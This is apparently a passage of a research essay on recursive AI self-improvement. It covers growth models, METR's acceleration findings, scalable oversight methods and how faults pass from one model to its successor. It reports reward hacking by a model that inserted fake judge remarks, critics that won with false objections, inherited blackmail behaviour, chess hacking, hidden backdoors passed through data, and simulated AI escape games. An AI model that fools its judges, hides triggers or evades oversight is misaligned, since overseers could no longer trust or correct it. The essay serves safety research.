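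These examples show that β is greater than zero, which the growth model already assumes. Whether growth slows depends on how β compares with λ, and Moore's law gives Thorstad less support on this than it seems to. Doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million over those 43 years. In Jones's equation, an 18-fold increase in research labour can sustain that growth only if β is about a fifth of λ. If the supply of chip researchers had grown in proportion to the chips, r would have been well above 1. That calculation may not apply to AI algorithms, and chip research needed capital as well as people. Even so, an 18-fold fall in productivity is small compared with the progress over the same period.

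Thorstad also points out that in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. This is partly due to the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten, and a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in that ratio. Neither the rating nor the ratio measures how much a gain helps with designing the next AI system, which is what matters for a chain of them.

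Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Kelly's proposal to use intermediate minds requires little more than that. Diminishing returns are a much stronger objection to the claim that successive AI systems would become thousands of times more intelligent than people.

### Slow experiments and Amdahl's law

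A process can also stall because one part of it stays slow. The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Suppose a share p of the original time goes on work that can become s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If p is 0.9, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, however large s is. Thorstad uses this example without naming the law. The same kind of limit applied to Licklider's 85%.

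In AI development, the slow part might be a training run. Suppose a generation takes 12 months, with nine months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research 10 times as fast, the generation takes 3.9 months, and even at 1,000 times as fast it takes just over three. Amdahl's law thus sets a minimum generation time, and Ord's argument needs only such a minimum to rule out an asymptote. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives three to four months as the usual outside estimate for the largest training runs.

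Individual researchers run into the same problem. In one of Kwa's cases, making coding 23 times as fast raises a researcher's total output only 2.75-fold, because the other parts of the job are a bottleneck.

Experiments need computing power as well as time. Suppose research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that progress depends on the square root of each. A company with a fixed number of chips then needs four times the labour to get twice the progress. In the growth model, this halves the effective value of λ. The earlier case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3 then has r = 1 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1, and the explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth. If better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, the same chips can run more experiments, which offsets some of the slowdown.

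Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* answers the argument from diminishing returns by pointing out that artificial researchers can be multiplied quickly. Training a human researcher takes decades, whereas a company can run as many copies of a trained AI system as its chips allow. Human science has coped with harder ideas by adding researchers, and AI could let that continue at a much faster rate. But λ still limits the gain. If it is 0.6, ten times as many researchers make progress about four times as fast, and the speedup will be smaller if copies of one model tend to think of the same experiments.

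Companies can also use the extra labour on the bottleneck itself. AI researchers could look for ways to shorten training, or to learn more from small experiments so that fewer large ones are needed. Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays the same, so it sets a firm limit only for work that nobody can shorten or avoid. Chip factories and some safety tests may be like that. Training runs are less certain, because algorithms that need less computation also make training faster. However, companies have often used such savings to train larger models instead.

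### What METR found at Anthropic

These arguments don't settle the value of r, so measurements matter a lot. The most detailed outside study of a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used for training), headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

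METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's version follows a design by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared the index's growth before and after October 2025 and found that growth was 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

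When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the change, because the estimate is a ratio to the company's own past.

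In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that recent unreleased models make it hard to maintain that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise little change of pace. Public releases alone could support that reading. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the finding was higher than at least one careful forecast.

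METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it relied on judgement for the rest. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The interviews contain evidence for both AI and other causes. Brinsa describes one researcher who used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and who can now try many more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff saw early signs of this.

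In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows in three steps how this could be true even if models are improving only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Model capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, and the growth of training compute has not sped up. If the two had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in algorithmic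 progress, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour must now be larger than it was at the start, and Cotra suggests about tenfold.

The agreement between the tenfold figure and the staff's 12-fold is encouraging but weak evidence. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People who enjoy a tool can overestimate the time it saves, and METR's developer trial in early 2025 found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Cotra's calculation is most useful for showing that a large increase in labour can produce only a modest increase in progress.

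It also shows that keeping progress at twice the old rate would take more help from AI each year, because the number of human staff grows at roughly its old rate while the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than before. If AI's contribution grows by more than this requires, progress speeds up again. Cotra thinks this could compound extremely quickly, and a simple extrapolation along these lines reaches superintelligence within a year.

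METR's measurement can't confirm this extrapolation. A single increase in the growth rate could come from r above 1, but it could also come from a one-off improvement, after which the pace would stay at its new level. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in its own data. The best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies started to develop models that reason at length and to rely more on reinforcement learning, or training by reward. That acceleration coincided with a new training method and didn't require AI systems to do the research. The twofold increase at Anthropic would be in addition to it.

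Readers also have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions, on the grounds that the information could help other AI developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the two things someone estimating r would most want to see. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR said it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot examine its reasons.

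### What pretraining loss adds

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. Loss has two advantages over a benchmark score. It does not reach 100% and stop being informative, and a company can measure it the same way on old and new models.

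OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on part of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

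gw offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so research and computing power that could have lowered the loss gradually had its effect all at once. The break coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't insist that this is right but thinks other explanations have to do better.

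If OpenAI was catching up on a backlog, the loss should soon return to roughly its old rate of decline, but if AI researchers are responsible, the rapid decline should continue after the backlog is gone. Less than a year of data after the break is too little to tell which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

Loss also misses a large part of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broad indices of capability. Three METR researchers suggested in December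 that this mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output. METR had reviewed this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual research.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had generally been too high, so outsiders had attributed to chips some of the progress that came from algorithms.

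If Kaplan is right, algorithms, which AI researchers can work on directly, have also mattered most to AI development. Fewer extra researchers would then be enough to explain METR's finding. Suppose algorithms account for three-quarters of progress instead of half. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve about 2.3 times as fast instead of three times. By Cotra's method of squaring, that would require about five times as much labour instead of nine.

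Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may train its final model with modest computing power after using a great deal on the experiments that showed how to do it. Algorithmic progress could therefore slow if experiments did, even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers.

### What a stall would look like

A stall would be easiest to recognise if AI systems did more and more of the research while models improved no faster. This would mean that falling returns were offsetting the extra labour, as in the growth model when β is larger than λ. Anthropic already tracks AI's share of its work, so this test mainly needs a reliable measure of progress. A growth rate that fell back to its level before October 2025 would be even stronger evidence, provided the company had not cut its research or its spending on chips.

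Generation times would be another sign of whether each generation speeds up the next. If training, experiments and checks still took several months while the research between them shrank to days, the slower steps would limit the total speedup, as Amdahl's law describes, and each further gain in research speed would shorten the generation by less. METR dated each model from the day it became available to most of Anthropic's staff. This tracks generations better than public release dates do, because an unreleased model can start helping with its successor months before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

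Money may also run short. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looks at the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, because revenue pays for more chips. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of about 8-fold early in 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. If Anthropic can't keep growing at that rate, the companies' ability to buy chips will grow more slowly too.

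Some apparent stalls would come from the tests, because scores stop rising as models approach full marks on a benchmark, even if the models keep getting better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Results also depend on which test is used. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The fourth, based on unusual programming tasks, showed a single steady trend. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. Progress may therefore be speeding up on the tasks that companies train for and continuing at its old pace elsewhere, and a chain of AI designers would need both kinds of ability.

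Comparing an older and a newer designer directly, as the AIDE² researchers did on a small scale, would avoid most of these problems. If an AI company repeated the comparison over several generations of models, the results would show whether the advantage of each new designer over the last was growing, holding steady or shrinking.

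## How a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system

Developers have to train every system in a chain of designers, and training needs a signal that separates good work from bad. AlphaZero got its signal from the rules of its games. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out that many useful tasks have no comparable signal. A person can judge whether a car drives well, but nobody can reliably judge a plan for a city's transit system by looking at it. Building the system and waiting ten years to see how well it works would be far too slow for training. Developers therefore tend to use a substitute they can measure, such as users' satisfaction, and this encourages reward hacking.

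An engineer designing a mind greater than her own can reward only what looks right to her if she can't judge the design. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker supervisor correctly judge a stronger system's work. Most of these methods use AI systems as helpers.

### Training a model to imitate a team

Christiano and colleagues proposed a method called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification. It starts from the fact that people can often answer with help what they cannot answer alone:

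1. A person receives a hard question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the next model to give that final answer directly.
5. The person gets copies of the next model and moves on to harder questions.

If A(n) is the nth model, the whole procedure is

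A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(person, A(n))).

"Amplify" covers the first three steps and "Distill" the fourth. The starting model can't give useful answers, so the first team is effectively just the person. Suppose the person always asks five smaller questions. The first trained model then imitates one person, the second imitates a person with five such helpers (six people in total), and the third imitates 31 people. The tenth imitates a team of about 2.4 million. Training rewards only the final answer, so the model may find shortcuts instead of working through the problem as that team would.

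Unlike AlphaZero's training, iterated amplification has no outside score to correct mistakes. The standard for a good answer comes entirely from how the person splits the questions and combines the replies. Christiano and colleagues designed it this way because they wanted the model to learn the person's goals along with the skills.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tested its method on five toy problems. One gave a rule for shuffling 64 items and asked where a given item would be after up to 63 shuffles. A question about 32 shuffles splits into two about 16, and so on. The models learned these problems almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. But a short program gave the demonstrations in place of a person,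 so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split real problems this way.

Some problems may require one mind to hold everything at once, so copies of a system working together may not be able to solve them. Christiano and colleagues reply that the teamwork can be very inefficient, because ten copies together need only do slightly better than one for the system to learn something useful from their answers.

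Errors can also build up, because each model imitates its team imperfectly and the next team needs several of that model's answers to all be right. If a question depends on five smaller answers, each right 98% of the time, all five are right only about 90% of the time, unless the person notices a mistake. The imitation may also fail on questions unlike those in training, where the model could be less cautious than the team. A variant in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore has the team inspect the model at intervals during training.

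### Helping people judge

In recursive reward modelling, the helpers assist with judging the work. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then use its predictions as the reward for training another model. In the recursive version, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems.

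Suppose a person has to compare two designs for an AI chip. One AI assistant estimates how hot each would run, another looks for faults in the circuits, and a third explains the trade-offs. The person reads their reports and picks a design. Developers train a reward model on many such choices and use it to train an AI that designs chips. The assistants were trained earlier in the same way, on narrower tasks that a person could judge with less help.

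This works only if judging is easier than designing at every level. That is often true, because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding one. But if an assistant makes a mistake the person can't see, the mistake affects the person's choices and, through them, the reward model. The chip-designing system is then rewarded for exploiting the mistake.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods for splitting a problem into small pieces assume a person can judge each piece correctly. Some pieces remain matters of judgement however small they are, such as how much a particular experiment reveals about a model's honesty. Combining the pieces is also hard. For example, ten research papers that all depend on the same theory of how models behave might provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues still think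 splitting a problem is useful as long as the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true of alignment research.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training models through debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, a person or a weaker model decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that an able opponent could find the flaw in a false answer and show it to the judge. If one model defends a 500-step proof that is too long for the judge to check in full, the opponent can point to an error in step 212, and the judge only has to check that step.

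Debate fails if the judge can't settle even the single step in dispute, or if confident language sways the judge more than evidence. A dishonest model might also spread its error across so many steps that no single one looks wrong, or the two models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Early experiments gave mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, and much less when the judge could read everything. So part of the benefit came from giving the judge evidence rather than from helping the judge reason. Three tests from 2026 gave clearer results.

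Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 decisions on questions about little-known developments in science and technology from judges who were not experts in the topics. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still little better than guessing between the two possible answers. Talking to a single adviser who argued for one answer did not improve accuracy. A weighted vote among several judges was the most accurate, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

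Debate did not reliably help when a weaker AI model was the judge. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. This matters for a chain of AI systems because most of its judges would be models.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a model judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and another copy of it criticised the solution or agreed with it. The exchange helped the judge in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking of their own when they had a critic. Where debate helped,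 the improvement came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, a company could test whether its critic is better than its judge at spotting wrong solutions and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Neither of these tests trained the debaters, which is a serious gap because training gives a model thousands of chances to discover what its judge will believe. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did train debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used mathematics problems with known answers, and kept the answers out of the reward so that they could see when the judge went wrong. The judge was a smaller model that solved about 67% of the test problems on its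 own.

They first trained a larger model on the judge's verdicts alone. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy began to fall. The model had learned to insert remarks written as if they were the judge's comments. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training, and the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Kenton and colleagues then had the same model also act as a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the small gain at the peak, because people who don't know the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and stop the training in time.

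The critic also learned tricks. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, although letting the first model reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits on the players, training with debate will by default teach them to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues also found that accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with false objections.

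Kenton and colleagues suggest that AI companies could naturally come to use each generation of models to judge the next. Their experiment is the closest test so far of one step in such a chain, and the result is encouraging. But mathematics is a favourable case because its answers are right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive errors to be much harder to spot in tasks that involve values or disputed judgements.

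### Learning more than the teacher knows

The methods above try to improve the supervisor's judgement. Another possibility is to train the stronger system on the supervisor's poor judgements and rely on it to make better ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. If the larger model does better than the small one, the result is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

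They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the same large model gets after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 90, a student that scores 80 has recovered 20 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 67%, while a student that scores 60 has recovered none.

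A student model can outperform its teacher because pretraining has already given it most of the ability it needs. The teacher's labels mainly show it which ability to use. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a simple version of this, in which the student already has the hard, general skills and the teacher supplies an easier, specialised one.

The 2023 results depended heavily on the task. When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. The figure rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also trained the student to favour its own confident predictions. The weakest teachers produced almost no gain on chess puzzles. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which ChatGPT response a person would prefer. This task is the closest of the three to alignment, because developers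 use such predictions to shape a model's behaviour.

Later work has explained some of the limits. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student beats its teacher only when training data is limited. With enough data, it ends up matching the teacher, including its mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same danger in a mathematical model, where a student with plenty of data corrects its teacher's errors early in training but can get worse if training continues. In OpenAI's language tests, stopping at the best moment recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

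Performance gap recovered can be calculated only for tasks with known answers, because the ceiling can't be computed without them. This limits the measure to practice runs, and researchers have since had AI agents try to raise it. Practice runs may also be easier than real use. Burns and colleagues noted that their models had been trained on a great deal of text by people who could already do the tasks, but no such text exists for abilities beyond human level. A future model may also predict human errors so well that it learns to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes exactly.

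### Chains of overseers

If a weak model can supervise a slightly stronger one, the stronger one might then supervise a model stronger still. Burns and colleagues tried this by placing two models of intermediate size between the teacher and the final student. This chain helped a good deal on chess puzzles, where students taught directly by a weak model stopped improving as they got larger, but students at the end of a chain kept improving. The chain helped only slightly on language tasks in preliminary tests, and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

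Training in several small steps worked in chess because a weak teacher did reasonably well with a student not much stronger than itself. On preferences, students recovered little of the performance gap even when it was small, so there was little reason to expect smaller steps to help.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how far a longer chain could reach. They used four games in which one model, the Guard, tries to catch or resist another, the Houdini. The games were Mafia, a party game in which the Guards look for a liar in their group; debate; finding a deliberate fault in a computer program; and a simulation in which an AI system tries to escape from a company. They gave each model a chess-style rating in both roles and compared the ratings with its general ability. They then estimated the chance that every step of a chain would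 succeed, using the best number of steps for each game.

For a final system 400 rating points above the first overseer, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a fault in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. The rates fall further as the final system gets stronger. The games are simple and the models were playing assigned roles, so these rates don't predict how real AI development will go, but they show that a chain of overseers does not guarantee control, even over a moderate gap.

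The study's result about the number of steps is more useful. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and skill in both roles grows at the same rate. The table applies the usual rating formula to two cases. In the first, catching a fault is much easier than hiding one, so an overseer has an 800-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. In the second, the overseer has no advantage.

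| Number of equal steps | Success with an 800-point advantage | Success with no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | less than 0.01% |

When the overseer has the advantage, each step is fairly safe, and five steps are much better than one. Ten are slightly worse than five, because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps between the overseer and its opponent. Without the advantage, a single step is very unlikely to succeed, and splitting it up lowers the odds further because the overseer has to beat a slightly stronger opponent several times in a row. Engels and colleagues also found that more steps help when skill at overseeing grows faster with general ability than skill at evading.

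### The arithmetic of ten steps

The risk of failure grows with the number of steps in a chain. If each of ten independent steps succeeds with probability 0.95, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. At 0.99 per step, that rises to about 0.90. A company that built 17 successors in three years, as in the earlier example with one-month generations, would have a 42% chance of getting every step right at 0.95 per step, and an 84% chance at 0.99.

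These figures assume that no failure is caught and retried. Suppose 5% of attempts fail, but tests catch four out of five failures and the company repeats those steps. Then only about 1% of the systems it accepts are faulty, and the chance that all ten steps are sound goes back up to about 0.90. Undetected failures therefore matter most, and a good test at each step can help more than a better training method.

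Real steps are unlikely to be independent, but this does not always make things worse. If every step relies on the same assumption, which has a 0.95 probability of being true, and nothing else can go wrong, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.95. The greater danger is that each successful step makes the next one harder. Flaws too small to count as failures might build up, or the systems might become harder to test. If the chance of success starts at 0.95 and drops by one percentage point at each step, the probability that all ten steps succeed is only 0.37.

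Dependence is more obviously harmful among the checks within one step. If three reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous faults, all three will miss one fault in a thousand when their errors are independent, but may all miss one in ten when they have the same blind spot.

AI reviewers seem to share blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that models give higher marks to models that resemble them. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger model from another family 67%, although the larger model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers. *CritICL* (2026) found that a small and a large Qwen model shared seven of the ten most common kinds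 of mistake. An overseer from the same family as its successor may therefore be especially likely to miss the successor's most common errors.

A supervisor from a different model family would help with this. Goel and colleagues also found that student models gain more from a weak teacher when the two are less alike. Kelly wanted minds unlike their predecessors for the designs they might find. Such a mind could therefore also catch mistakes that a more familiar one would overlook.

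### Whether small steps are safer

The main safety argument for intermediate systems is that people may be able to supervise a system slightly beyond them, and that system may be able to help them supervise the next one, even though nobody could supervise the final system directly. The chess results and the first column of success rates in the table of steps support this. A chain with a 60% chance of success would also be much better than a single leap with a 1% chance.

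But small steps only help with errors caused by the size of the gap between supervisor and student. If the first supervisor's judgement is wrong for another reason, as it may be about human values or evidence of a model's motives, the chain passes the mistake on, and each model learns it from a more capable teacher than the last. The poor results on human preferences in 2023 are a reason for caution, although they came from simple methods and much older models.

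The argument also assumes that developers can choose the size of a step. They choose how much computing power and data to use, but they find out what the new model can do only after training it. A model that is slightly better than its predecessor on average might be far better at one thing, such as writing persuasive arguments or finding security flaws. The older model might then be unable to supervise the new model's work in that area, even if it could follow nearly everything else the new model did.

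## What a successor inherits from the system that built it

A model that trains, tests or writes code for its successor can pass on its faults along with its abilities. The table gives an example of each main route.

| Route | Example of an inherited fault | How people might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The older model writes practice answers that flatter the user | By reading a sample of the answers |
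| Labels | It marks confident wrong answers as correct | By marking a sample again themselves |
| Reward models | It prefers long answers to accurate ones | Answers get longer but no more accurate |
| Code | Its training software skips all the data in one language | By reviewing the code, or from poor results in that language |
| Tests | It leaves out the mistakes it makes itself | Nothing fails, so perhaps only after release |

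Faulty tests do the most harm, because they can also hide bad data, labels, rewards and code.

### Habits that survive filtering

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that deleting bad examples from training data often works surprisingly poorly. The post examines "hereditary traits" of Gemini models, such as a refusal to believe that the year is 2026 and a tendency to blackmail someone in a contrived test.

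The researchers trained the same Gemini base model on 10,000 prompts several times, changing only which model had written the answers. Date confusion and blackmail both appeared when a more advanced Gemini model wrote the answers, but largely disappeared when other companies' models wrote them. For the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, replacing Gemini's answers with another model's removed the date confusion, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

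Google DeepMind does not know exactly why a new model still picks up a habit after the answers that show it are deleted. Milder versions of the habit may remain in the other answers, and the model may learn it from those. A company may therefore need a teacher without the habit to show the new model better behaviour.

### Subliminal learning

Traits can also pass through data that has no visible connection to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time, and the trained copy did so more than 60% of the time.

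The researchers repeated the experiment with a malicious teacher, a model trained to write insecure code. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* notes that they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The students still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for students of harmless teachers. Brodsky's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that traits also passed through code and worked solutions to math problems.

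Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters missed some meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied in Scientific American that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from.

The effect largely failed when the student came from a different base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but had no such effect on Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why the base matters. Both weights start at 1. The network's preference for owls is *a*, and its output when prompted for a number is *a* + *b*. Training a teacher to prefer owls raises *a* to 2, so its number rises from 2 to 3. A student that starts from the original weights is then trained to output 3. Gradient descent, the usual training method, raises both weights equally,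 to 1.5. The student's preference for owls therefore rises from 1 to 1.5, though its training data never mentioned owls. In a different network, where the preference for owls is *a* − *b*, the same training would leave that preference at 0.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Let Δ be the small change in weights that made the teacher, and J the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. If the student starts from the teacher's original weights and learns to copy its outputs, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, averaged over the training data. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

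Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. The first step therefore cannot take the student away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. The proof covers only a small step, so it doesn't say how much of a trait will pass on in full training.

### How far the effect extends

An owl preference is harmless and simple. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated traits:

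- A teacher learned to count letters in a text. A student trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy, while the teacher scored 95.2%.
- Another teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number sequences did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with a man's name.
- A third teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

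The French result is the most worrying for anyone testing a successor because it involved a backdoor, a hidden rule that links a trigger to a behaviour. A test without the trigger will not reveal it. But the setting was artificial, because the students in the chess experiment and the main French one were trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next words or numbers, which carry more information than its finished text. Dubiński and colleagues also got the backdoor to pass through finished text alone, but needed 50 times as much data.

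Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained every weight, and it usually weakened or vanished when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* replies that the earlier experiments used too little data and one fixed learning rate. With a tuned rate and up to a million examples instead of 10,000, training every weight also passed on the trait. An AI company has far more data, though its data are much more varied.

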